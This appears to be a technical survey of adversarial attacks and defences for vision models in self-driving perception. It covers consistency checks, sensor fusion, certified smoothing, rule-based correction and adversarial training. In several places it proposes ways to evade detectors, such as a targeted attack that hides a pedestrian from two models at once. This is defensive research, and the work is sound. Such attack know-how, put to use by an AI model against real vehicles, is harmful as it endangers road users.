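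Training used only L∞ attacks, which may explain part of the failure under L2. On a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.7, so an L2 budget of 3.0 allows larger perturbations than any used in training. On an STL-10 image at its usual resolution, the same change has an L2 length of 5.2, so 3.0 is the smaller budget.

The signatures did not help detection. Removing them lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, though the verifier made more mistakes on clean images. The adaptive training mattered far more. In one CIFAR-10 run, removing it lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.01.

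These results pass Tramèr's test easily. On CIFAR-10, the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors add up to 70%, so the system protects at least 30% of images at 8/255 against the L∞ attacks in the test. That implies a slow classifier with 30% accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79% of the best robust classifier in the comparison. The verifier is strong because it learns the correct labels of attacked images, which is robust classification. Like robust classifiers, it is less accurate on clean images. It is right on 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93% for the classifier it checks.

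## Checks across separate tasks, sensors and models

A rule such as "every bicycle is a vehicle" compares parts of one model's output, so an attacker who controls that model can satisfy the rule. A defender can instead compare outputs from models that perform different tasks, or readings from different sensors. The attacker then has to cause matching errors in every model to keep the outputs consistent, and may be unable to manipulate some of the sensors.

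### Lips and sound

Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, applied this idea to recognisers that use both a speaker's voice and a video of the mouth. Their detector uses SyncNet, an existing network that tests whether a voice matches a moving mouth. SyncNet computes a distance between each window of five video frames and the sound at every offset of up to one second either way. Its confidence is the median distance minus the smallest. For example, if the smallest distance is 4 and the median is 11, the confidence is 7. If noise raises the smallest distance to 8, the confidence drops to 3.

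The recogniser was 97% accurate on single words from BBC programmes. The fast gradient sign method lowered its accuracy to between 10% and 38%, and the detector's AUC against this attack was between 0.83 and 0.99. A version with many small steps was more effective and harder to detect. It lowered the accuracy to almost zero with smaller changes to the video, and the AUC fell to between 0.77 and 0.90.

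None of the attacks tried to keep SyncNet's confidence high, but an attacker could add that confidence score to the loss, since SyncNet is a neural network with usable gradients. The check also ignores the transcript, so a perturbation that changes the transcribed words without lowering SyncNet's confidence will pass. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) adds that an attack can exploit the link between sound and picture to create inconsistencies inside the model.

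### How much harder is it to fool two tasks?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which several tasks share a backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. They define vulnerability as the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in the average loss over M tasks. This is proportional to the length of the average gradient. If the tasks' gradients are equally large, average out to zero over the data and all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their result becomes

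$$\text{vulnerability} \propto \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

Four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0) are half as vulnerable as one, because their gradients partly cancel. With ρ = 0.5, four tasks are 0.79 times as vulnerable as one, and adding more tasks cannot reduce this below 0.71.

Attacking two unrelated tasks at once takes a modestly larger step than attacking one. A small step midway between the two gradients raises each loss by 71% as much as an equally long step aimed at that task alone, and making the step 41% longer makes up the difference. A consistency check may get less protection than this, because it needs tasks related closely enough to contradict each other.

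In experiments with up to 11 tasks, training on several tasks raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by up to 7 percentage points when the attack targeted every task. Errors on other tasks fell by up to 60%. But a 2022 study by Ghamizi and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks, and that adding an easily fooled task can weaken the whole model.

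### Comparing edges in depth and segmentation

Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, turned agreement between tasks into a detector. Their network has one shared encoder and produces two outputs from a street photograph: a class for every pixel and an estimate of its distance from the camera. At the outline of a car, the colour, the class and the distance usually all change. The check works as follows:

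1. Find the edges in the photograph, the class map and the depth map.
2. Compare the three sets of edges in pairs, using a standard measure of how similar two images are.
3. Raise an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

The agreement was loose even on clean images. The average similarity was 0.21 between photograph and classes, 0.36 between photograph and depth, and 0.44 between classes and depth. Shadows and textures create edges in the photograph that do not appear in the outputs.

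The table shows the share of images that the check flagged at a false alarm rate of 5%. Here ε is the root-mean-square change, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale. KITTI, like Cityscapes, is a collection of street scenes.

| Change to the image | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | Cityscapes, ε = 4 | Cityscapes, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 49% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| PGD on the class map | 31% | 71% | 85% | 100% |
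| PGD on both outputs | 26% | 74% | 84% | 100% |
| PGD on both outputs and the check | 28% | 76–77% | 83–85% | 99% |
| Orthogonal PGD | 26% | 62% | 89% | 100% |

The check flagged random noise at least as often as attacks. Noise adds edges to the photograph that match nothing in the outputs, so the check is probably detecting partly noise rather than false outputs. A grainy night photograph might also trigger it. At ε = 2 on KITTI, the check flagged fewer than one in ten PGD images, little more than the false alarm rate.

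The second task improved detection only slightly. Against the fast gradient sign method on Cityscapes, the full check caught 75% of attacks on average over six attack strengths, while a version that only compared the depth map with the photograph caught 73%.

For their adaptive attack, Klingner and colleagues maximised

$$J = J_{\text{depth}} + J_{\text{seg}} - \mu\, J_{\text{con}}$$

The first two terms measure the errors in the outputs, and J_con measures disagreement between the edges. The detection rate barely changed, and the paper concludes that the detector "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge". The evidence does not support such a strong claim, because raising μ from 0.01 to 1 changed the detection rates by at most 3 percentage points, which suggests that J_con had little influence on the search at either weight.

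The attack also tried to make both outputs as wrong as possible. Someone who wants to hide one car could instead aim for a class map and a depth map that both show empty road where the car is. The two maps would agree, and the car's outline in the photograph would be a small mismatch in a large image. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that their check may miss local changes and suggest running it on separate patches of the image.

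### Matching boxes with masks

Chen and colleagues designed their check partly to overcome this weakness, by matching individual boxes with individual masks. With a boxes, b masks and m matches, their harmonic-mean score simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Ten boxes, eight masks and six matches give a score of 12/18 = 0.67. If an attack adds 20 phantom boxes without matching masks, the score falls to 12/38 = 0.32.

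The researchers combined six object detectors with five segmentation models to make 30 pairs. They attacked each model separately on 1,000 street images from BDD100K, using 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair, above 0.95 for most, and 0.999 for the best. A budget of 16/255 is large, and smaller perturbations were harder to detect, but they also did less damage. One object detector's accuracy score (out of 100) fell from 30.2 to 18.7 at 4/255 and to 0.18 at 16/255.

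The best pairs of models in this test shared the same type of backbone, even though attacks on one model transferred easily to the other. An attack on Faster R-CNN lowered the accuracy score of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same type of backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. It lowered the score of Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a different backbone, only from 21.0 to 9.4.

The same perturbation can fool two models without making their outputs agree, because ordinary PGD rewards any error, whether or not the false objects have the same labels and positions in both outputs. The perturbation corrupts similar features in both models, but their later layers turn these features into different false objects. For example, Faster R-CNN reported many more false riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did.

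Chen and colleagues say dissimilar pairs have a lower AUC because the attack fails to transfer, which leaves the outputs more consistent. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a fooled model and a correct one should also disagree. Disagreement without any attack probably contributes too, since dissimilar pairs scored slightly lower on clean images, where Mask2Former reported many non-existent objects.

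### Did the adaptive attack go far enough?

An attacker who knows about the check can target both models at once. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack maximised

$$L = \beta\, L_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)\left(L_{\text{det}} + L_{\text{seg}}\right)$$

L_det and L_seg are the losses of the two models. L_con is the cosine similarity between their object proposals, taken before each model removes duplicates. The table shows the results for one pair of models.

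| Attack | Accuracy of boxes | Accuracy of masks | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Object detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both models and agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack still ruined both outputs, and it raised the consistency score well above that of the other attacks. Increasing β made the attack harder to detect, but the AUC was still 0.95 at β = 0.995. At that setting, agreement is weighted 199 times as heavily as the models' errors, but the ratio means little by itself because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, while the other losses can be much larger.

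Chen and colleagues did not report a stronger attack, but theirs could clearly be improved. The cosine similarity of raw proposals is only loosely related to the number of final boxes and masks that match. The attack also did not give the two models a common target. An attacker could choose one false list of objects, such as the true list without a pedestrian, and run a targeted attack on both models until each outputs it. ADC used a similar fixed target against SCEME. If this worked, the outputs would match almost perfectly, and the accuracy scores would hardly fall because only one object would be missing.

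The choice of models also matters. The accuracy scores show that the tested pair was RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, which have different types of backbone. Chen and colleagues recommend similar backbones, but they base this on attacks that did not try to make the outputs agree. The recommendation could be bad advice against an attacker who does, because one perturbation should be able to control two similar models more easily than two different ones.

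Even an attack on one model can evade the check if it changes only one object. Suppose a scene has ten boxes and ten masks, all matching, and the attack removes a pedestrian's box. The score is then 18/19 ≈ 0.95, higher than the average for clean images. The pedestrian still has a mask but no box, yet a threshold low enough to pass ordinary images would pass this one too.

A stricter rule could raise an alarm at every unmatched object, but ordinary errors would make it unusable. If each model misses 5% of objects independently, the two disagree on 9.5% of objects. They would disagree on at least one object in 63% of scenes with ten objects.

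Chen and colleagues also drove a test car towards a printed stop sign designed to fool only the object detector. At distances of 25 and 20 metres, the detector missed the sign but the segmentation model found it, and the check logged an alert.

### Does it move like a person?

*PercepGuard* checks whether an object's label matches its movement. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), which introduced it, describes an attacker who puts a screen on the back of a car so that the self-driving car behind it detects a person and brakes on a motorway. The object detector draws a box around the object in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, then predicts the object's class using only the position, height and width of the boxes. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the detector's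 label. The check usually needs only five frames.

The next table shows attacks that try to make the object detector label a car as a person. The first four rows use real driving videos. The others use a simulator, where the check also receives the speed of its own car and the object's relative speed. Each result is fooling rate × bypass rate = undetected success rate.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Result |
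|---|---|---|
| Ignores the check, 60 × 60 pixels | Camera | 92.9% × 0% = 0% |
| Adaptive, 20 × 20 pixels | Camera | 73.3% × 1.3% = 0.9% |
| Adaptive, 40 × 40 pixels | Camera | 80.5% × 9.7% = 7.8% |
| Adaptive, 60 × 60 pixels | Camera | 87.6% × 14.3% = 12.6% |
| Adaptive, speeds known | Camera | 88.8% × 0.7% = 0.6% |
| Adaptive, speeds known | Camera and lidar | 89.9% × 2.1% = 1.9% |
| Adaptive, speeds known | Camera and own speed sensor | 90.5% × 14.7% = 13.3% |
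| Adaptive, speeds known | All three | 90.9% × 27.3% = 24.8% |

The adaptive attack can succeed because a patch may change the shape of the boxes as well as the label. When one car follows another at 30 miles an hour, the car in front hardly moves in the picture. If the attack makes that car's box tall and narrow, its track looks like that of a pedestrian seen from a slow or stationary car. A check that also uses the following car's speed can rule out a pedestrian, because no pedestrian could keep up at 30 miles an hour.

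Man and colleagues say that the two speeds raised the detection rate from 86% to 99%, but the 86% comes from real videos and the 99% from the simulator. The simulator results are easier to compare with each other. Falsifying the car's own speed helped the attacker much more than falsifying data from the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and provided the relative speed. The check can partly infer relative speed from how quickly a box grows or shrinks, but it can infer little about the car's own speed from the boxes.

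In physical tests with a screen or projector, the check caught 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive. Other groups got weaker results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested *PercepGuard* on 147 attacked tracks and reports an F1 score of 0.781. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that *PercepGuard* caught 95.9% of attacks but had a false alarm rate of 23%, far above the 5% its designers had measured. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, partly because attacks sometimes failed for a few frames, which made the object seem to jump and therefore move too fast.

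The check covers only wrong labels. If an attack hides a pedestrian from the start, there are no boxes to track and nothing to compare. *VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, addresses attacks on the tracker itself by reconstructing an object's parts and matching them with the detector and tracker outputs.

### Size, texture and behaviour together

*PhySense* draws on more evidence than a track of boxes. It estimates each object's position in three dimensions and then considers four things: size, surface texture, movement and interactions with other objects. A car behind a mislabelled vehicle, for example, still keeps its distance from it. The system chooses labels for the whole scene at once, by looking for those that maximise

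$$E = \sum_k \left[\sum_{f} p(y_k \mid f) + \sum_{b} p_b(k)\, w_1(y_k) + \sum_{j} w_2(y_k, y_j)\right]$$

Here y_k is the label of object k. The first sum covers size and texture, the second covers types of behaviour b that fit the label, and the third covers objects j that interact with k. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from training. If a chosen label differs from the object detector's, the system raises an alarm and can suggest a correction.

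*PhySense* detected over 99% of wrong labels in non-adaptive attacks on three collections of driving scenes, with false alarm rates of up to 5%. It restored the correct label about 98% of the time. Removing evidence about size lowered this rate to 70%, while removing any one of the other three kinds of evidence lowered it to between 83% and 89%.

Yu and colleagues then tried three adaptive strategies:

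- Attacking the analysis of texture and behaviour led to at least one bypass for 12.0% of the adversarial examples.
- Optimising for the final outputs of both systems did so for 7.0%.
- Exploiting the labels that *PhySense* carries over from earlier frames never worked.

These figures are encouraging, especially since a single bypass on a sequence counted as a success. But the first strategy did not alter size, although removing size had done the most damage. Parts of *PhySense* have no usable gradient, so the attacks used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate patterns and keeps the best. Athalye and colleagues had overcome this kind of problem with smooth approximations, but Yu and colleagues do not report trying them. They acknowledge that the second strategy could do better with unlimited time and queries, since each candidate had to be run through all the training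 samples.

The evidence also comes from fewer separate sources than there are features, because size, texture and movement all depend on the same camera. An attack on the model that estimates three-dimensional boxes could change the apparent size and movement together.

### Cameras, lidar and speed sensors

A second sensor can provide evidence that a perturbation of the camera image cannot change. By Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification, a robust detector implies a robust classifier. Such a detector is less surprising when the attacker cannot alter the second sensor, because the classifier could use that sensor too. The *PercepGuard* results depended heavily on which sensors the attacker controlled. The undetected success rate was 0.6% when the attacker controlled only the camera and 24.8% when the attacker controlled all three sensors.

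There is less evidence that comparing a camera with lidar works reliably. When Yu and colleagues used lidar for the three-dimensional boxes in *PhySense*, its accuracy was only 85.6%. The lidar model sometimes missed objects even though nobody had tampered with the laser measurements. A check that treated every such miss as a contradiction would raise many false alarms.

Two sensors can also fail for the same reason. Both measure the same object, so an attacker who can change the object may be able to fool them together. Stickers should affect a camera much more than lidar, because they do not change an object's shape. But Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Cao and colleagues that altered the shape of traffic cones. The title of Cao's paper describes the threat as "Invisible for both camera and LiDAR".

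Attacks that make gradual changes can also evade consistency checks. *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants* presents a slow attack that gets past SAVIOR, which compares sensor readings with a physical model of the vehicle. The paper then adds a lidar sensor and a module that tests whether the camera and lidar are observing the same physical scene, and finds that this helps identify subtle attacks. *AD$^2$* (2026) instead compares images from cameras with overlapping views, as well as successive frames from each camera. A sticker on another car could appear in both views, so overlapping cameras should help most when an attacker can tamper with only one of them.

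### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Sharing a backbone reduces the computation a check needs, but it also means the attacker needs to corrupt only one set of features. Klingner and colleagues' network produces both outputs in one run at 20 images a second, and comparing the edges takes almost no extra time. Chen and colleagues run two complete models, which take up 350 megabytes, also at 20 images a second. *PhySense* adds about 0.04 seconds per input to the object detector's running time.

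A better test of separate models would include pairs with similar backbones and pairs with dissimilar ones, and run a targeted attack on each pair to make both models output the same false list of objects. It would report how often the attack both removes the object and passes the check at a fixed false alarm rate. None of these experiments did this for boxes and masks, so high detection rates against untargeted attacks are weak evidence about whether an attacker could hide one pedestrian from both models.

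The vehicle must also respond when the models disagree. If one model reports a pedestrian and the other an empty road, braking is safer if the pedestrian is real, but on a motorway it is dangerous if there is no one there. *PhySense* offers a corrected label, but a check that only compares two outputs does not show which one is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' road test, the alert was only logged and did not affect the car's driving.

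## Robust models and guarantees for structured outputs

When a consistency check finds a contradiction, the operator still has to decide what to do. Other defences try to keep the output correct during the attack. Some come with a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can cause a certain kind of error. This proof also covers future attacks within that budget, whereas the evidence for the detectors described so far depends on the strongest attack tried against them. However, the budgets are small, and the certificate usually guarantees less than a fully correct output.

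### Randomised smoothing

Several of these certificates use randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented in 2019 for classifiers that give one label. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. As Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, explain, this answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length of at most

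$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, an answer returned for 75% of the noisy copies is safe up to a distance of 0.17, and one returned for 95% is safe up to 0.41.

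The guarantee works because noisy copies of two similar images look much alike. If an answer has probability p on noisy copies of the original, its probability on noisy copies of an image at distance r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), for any model. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, an attacker who moves the image by 0.25 cannot lower the probability below 0.74, so the answer is still the most likely one. The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%.

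### Guaranteeing a number of correct labels

Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, extended smoothing to multi-label classifiers. Their system asks the classifier for k′ labels on each noisy copy and returns the k labels that come up most often. If L(x) is the set of true labels and g_k the system's output, the certificate is a number e for which

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le R} \left|L(x) \cap g_k(x+\delta)\right| \ge e$$

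At least e of the true labels therefore stay in the output under any perturbation δ of length R or less.

Considering the labels together gives the system a stronger guarantee. Suppose a photograph shows a person and a bicycle, the classifier names one label for each noisy copy, and the system returns three labels. The classifier names "person" for 40% of the copies, "bicycle" for another 40%, and false labels for the remaining 20%. The attacker may move the image by one standard deviation of the noise.

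- Taken alone, "person" could fall from 40% to 10.5%, and so could "bicycle".
- Together, the two can fall from 80% to no less than 43.7%, so the stronger one keeps at least 21.9%.
- All false labels together can rise to at most 56.3%, so the weakest of any three has at most 18.8%.

An attack could remove both true labels from the output only if three false labels overtook them, which is impossible with these numbers. At least one true label therefore stays in the output, although neither is individually guaranteed to.

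On 500 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, with three returned labels and R = 0.5, the certified precision was 31.3% and the certified recall 66.4%. This precision means that, on average, 0.94 of the three labels are certain to be correct. It is low partly because a photograph with one true label can score at most one third. An earlier certificate, which considers each label separately, gave a precision of 24.3% and a recall of 51.6%.

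The budget of 0.5 is small. Changing every value in a 448-by-448-pixel image by one step on the 0-to-255 scale gives an L2 length of 3.0. The 2022 graph-consistent attacks on label hierarchies used perturbations of about that size, so they fall well outside the certified range.

### Certifying labels one at a time against patches

An L2 certificate is of little use against a printed patch, because the attacker can change the small area under the patch by any amount. *PatchDEMUX* defends against patches by splitting multi-label classification into separate yes-or-no questions, one for each label, and protecting each answer with an existing certified defence for single-label classifiers.

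The experiments use PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image behind masks. The 36 masks are arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. If the classifier answers correctly on the clean image under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. All labels can share the same masked copies, so 80 labels take little more time than one.

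An attacker with a single patch also has to choose where to put it. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle and people, and for each of these labels, some patch could remove it. If the dog and bicycle labels are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and the people label only to one near the top, a single patch can remove at most two of the three labels, so the guaranteed recall is one third instead of zero.

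The table gives average precision, which summarises the share of reported labels that are correct as the classifier reports more of them. The patch covers up to 2% of the image.

| | MS COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Defence, no attack | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| Defence, guaranteed against any single patch | 44.9% | 56.0% |

Taking the patch's location into account raised the guaranteed figure on COCO by about 3 percentage points. Many objects in COCO are small, so a mask can hide the object as well as the patch, and certification then fails. Larger patches need larger masks, and the guarantee almost disappears for a patch covering 32% of the image, although a version without special training still reached 70% on clean photographs. Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 16 saves computation and lowered results by at most 2 points.

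### Certified segmentation and abstaining

A segmentation network has far more outputs to protect. Fischer and colleagues first considered smoothing the complete label map as a single answer. This fails because changing one pixel's label makes a different map. Even with only 100 pixels, if each is independently labelled correctly on 95% of noisy copies, the whole map is correct on only 0.6% of them, so no map comes close to a majority.

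Smoothing each pixel separately creates two other problems. If the certificate has to cover every pixel, it fails when a single pixel is unstable. Each pixel also needs its own statistical test, so errors accumulate. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so a 0.1% chance of error for each could produce around 2,100 false guarantees.

SegCertify labels a pixel only if one class wins more than a share τ of the noisy copies, and otherwise abstains. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ) for all labelled pixels. The Holm method, a standard correction for multiple tests, keeps the chance of even one false guarantee in the image at or below 0.1%.

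Blank pixels mostly lie where classes meet or where the network would have been wrong. On 100 Cityscapes images at full resolution, with τ = 0.75 and a radius of 0.17, the system left 11% of pixels blank and labelled 88% correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network trained without noise. The average overlap between predicted and true regions fell further, from 0.81 to 0.59, which suggests that small or rare classes lost the most accuracy. A distant pedestrian, for example, could be left entirely blank.

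An attack within the radius cannot give a labelled pixel another class, but it can make the system leave that pixel blank. The proof shows that the model still predicts the original class on more than half of the noisy copies, but not that this share stays above τ. The theorem as printed is therefore slightly too strong, because it rules out any change in the output. An attacker could hide an object by causing blanks, although an operator would see that the system had no answer there.

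Certification is slow and covers only very small changes to the image. Processing an image with 100 noisy copies took 93 seconds instead of half a second. Changing every value in a Cityscapes image by one intensity level gives an L2 length of 9.8, nearly 60 times the certified radius. Larger radii are possible, but at a radius of 0.82, with a lower-resolution version of the network, only 77% of pixels were labelled correctly and 20% were left unlabelled.

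Later work tries to reduce these losses. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) uses an image-generating model to remove the added noise before segmentation. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives unstable pixels a broader class where possible, so a pixel whose label switches between "car" and "bus" might be labelled "vehicle" instead of being left unlabelled.

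### Using rules to correct the answer

Rules can help choose an answer as well as flag a suspicious one. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combines a traffic-sign classifier with auxiliary models that recognise shapes, colours and contents. It uses *permissive* rules, which state sufficient conditions (a sign that contains the word "STOP" is a stop sign), and *preventative* rules, which state necessary conditions (a stop sign must be an octagon).

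Each rule and the main classifier has a weight, learned from data. The probability of a final answer o is

$$P(o) \propto \exp\left(b_o + w_*\,[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,[o \Rightarrow s_j]\right)$$

The outputs of the main, permissive and preventative models are s_*, s_i and s_j. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and b_o accounts for how common each answer is.

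Suppose an attack makes the main classifier report a stop sign, while the other models detect neither an octagon nor the word "STOP". Let the weights be 1.5 for the classifier, 2 for the word rule and 3 for the shape rule, and let b_o be zero.

| | "Stop sign" | "Not a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Main classifier agrees | 1.5 | 0 |
| Word rule holds | 2 | 2 |
| Shape rule holds | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 5 |

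The probability of a stop sign is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18%, so the system overrides its main classifier. The missing word does not affect this probability, because a permissive rule does not count a word's absence as evidence.

### When auxiliary models help

The auxiliary models can be weak, but they have to remain useful during an attack. Let α be the rate at which they are right in the cases their rule is meant to settle, and ε the rate at which they are wrong in the opposite cases (in this formula ε is not a perturbation budget). Gürel and colleagues work out a simple case in which the main classifier is right on every clean input and wrong on every attacked one. With n equally good models of each kind, the system's average accuracy over clean and attacked inputs is at least

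$$1 - \exp\left(-2n(\alpha - \varepsilon)^2\right)$$

If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, five models of each kind guarantee 97%. If the gap between α and ε is only 0.1, it takes about 150 of each kind to guarantee 95%.

The theorem assumes that the models' errors are independent, given the true answer and whether there is an attack. This is plausible if the attacker targets only the main classifier. But an attacker who optimises one perturbation against every model is trying to make the models' errors coincide, and the formula then no longer applies.

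The experiments used 12 kinds of German traffic sign. An attack on the main classifier with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 43%, while the complete system was still 72% accurate. On clean images, the system lowered accuracy only from 99.4% to 98.3%. Against sticker attacks on stop signs, it raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. The white-box attacks targeted only the main classifier, so they were not adapted to the rest of the system. Gürel and colleagues also attacked a substitute trained to imitate the whole system, but that is a weaker test than a white-box attack on all the system's models together.

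A related approach avoids the independence assumption. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) takes limits on how far an attack can change the confidence of each "sensor", a network that predicts one fact, and uses them to bound how far the attack can shift the conclusion that the rules produce. Existing certificates can provide the limits for the sensors. On a collection of primate images, certified robustness was above 50% when an attacker could alter half of the sensors with an L2 budget of 0.5. *CARE* (2022), another certified system of this type, approximates the probabilities with variational inference because exact calculation is slow when there are many rules.

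### Training segmentation networks on attacks

Adversarial training teaches a network to label attacked inputs correctly by including them in its training data. It doesn't guarantee robustness, and how well it seems to work depends on how strong the test attacks are. Xiao and colleagues, who designed the patch check, thought adversarial training would be hard to adapt to segmentation. Segmentation networks later trained this way seemed to prove them wrong, until better attacks showed that some of them had almost no robustness.

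Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, traced part of the problem to the usual attack loss, cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. A pixel still labelled correctly with p = 0.9 contributes 0.1, while a pixel already labelled wrongly with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99. The attack is therefore driven mostly by pixels whose labels it has already changed.

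The proposed remedy, SEA, combines three attacks. The first ignores pixels the model already misclassifies. The second does the same but gives more weight to rare classes. The third uses a loss whose gradient vanishes as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches zero. Each attack starts with twice the permitted perturbation budget and reduces it in stages, which helps keep the search from getting stuck. SEA then keeps the most damaging results.

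On Pascal VOC, DDC-AT, an adversarially trained network from 2021, labelled 92.8% of pixels correctly on clean images but only 0.2% under SEA at a budget of 2/255. Croce and colleagues got much better results by starting from an already robust image classifier and training it for segmentation with five-step attacks. Their network labelled 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean images and 71.7% under SEA at 8/255. Its overlap score fell from 75% to 35%, so the errors disproportionately affected smaller classes.

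The next table shows what different attacks did to this network at a larger budget, 12/255. It includes results from *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies each pixel's gradient by p^(1−q). The attack starts at q = −2, where it concentrates on pixels that the network gets right with high confidence, and gradually raises q to 1, which is ordinary cross-entropy. CosPGD, an earlier attack, also gives confident pixels more weight.

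| Attack | Pixels still correct |
|---|---|
| CosPGD with its original search | 56.6% |
| CosPGD with the staged budget | 34.6% |
| Cross-entropy on correct pixels only, staged budget | 31.5% |
| TsallisPGD | 30.7% |
| SEA | 28.1% |
| Several fixed values of q, best result for each image | 27.2% |

The better search lowered the figure for CosPGD by 22 points without changing its loss. The newer attacks have since changed the estimate very little. At 8/255, combining several values of q gave 71.2%, compared with SEA's 71.7%, which is good evidence that the robustness at that budget is real. However, SEA has no black-box attack, so it could still overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients.

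### A newer training method with a weaker test

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, changed the attack used during training. Their method, EroSeg-AT, starts with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises that limit to 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three. The idea is that changes to uncertain pixels will spread to the more stable ones around them.

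A DeepLabv3 network trained on Pascal VOC with EroSeg-AT, using seven-step attacks, had an overlap score of 71.5% on clean images and 26.6% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The best competing method scored 69.3% and 26.0%. EroSeg-AT therefore seems to preserve clean performance better, but its gain under attack is small.

The scores reported under attack are probably too high. Doubling the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 lowered the score from 39.9% to 26.6%, with no sign of levelling off. In the same experiments, an undefended PSPNet still scored 6.2% under 20 steps, whereas Matyasko and colleagues reduced an undefended PSPNet to 0.1% with an eighth of that budget. Song and colleagues did not test their networks with SEA, so how much of the reported robustness would hold against it is unknown.

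### Accuracy, computation and budget

The defences below use different images and measures, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

| Defence | Without defence or attack | With defence, no attack | With defence, under attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PatchDEMUX*, COCO, average precision | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9%, guaranteed | One patch, 2% of the image |
| SegCertify, Cityscapes, correct pixels | 97% | 88% | 88% correct or blank, guaranteed | L2 length of 0.17 |
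| Adversarial training, VOC, correct pixels | 93.4% | 92.7% | 71.7%, in tests | 8/255 per pixel value |

Adversarial training protects against by far the largest perturbations of the whole image. It adds no computation once the network is in use, but with five attack steps, each round of training takes six times as much. Starting from a robust classifier reduced the number of rounds needed from 300 to 50, although somebody has to train that classifier first. Smoothing requires 100 or more runs of the network for every image, which is too slow for a moving car at the speeds that Fischer and colleagues measured.

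### Does any certificate cover the whole output?

None of these certificates guarantees in general that the complete output is free of contradictions. MultiGuard guarantees only that a certain number of labels are correct. Suppose it returns four labels for the photograph of the cyclist and guarantees that three are correct. The output could then be "person", "bicycle", "vehicle" and a false label. This is a contradiction because "bicycle" appears without its parent label, "wheeled vehicle". Returning a fixed number of labels can also break a hierarchy without any attack, because the cut-off may keep a label but drop its parent.

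*PatchDEMUX* guarantees a correct and therefore consistent output if it certifies every label, including the absent ones. If it certifies "bicycle" but not the parent label "vehicle", a patch might still remove "vehicle" and leave "bicycle". SegCertify comes closer to guaranteeing consistency. Its guarantees hold for all labelled pixels at once, so an attack within the certified radius cannot create a new contradiction between them. However, SegCertify can leave some pixels unlabelled, and any contradiction that existed before the attack may remain.

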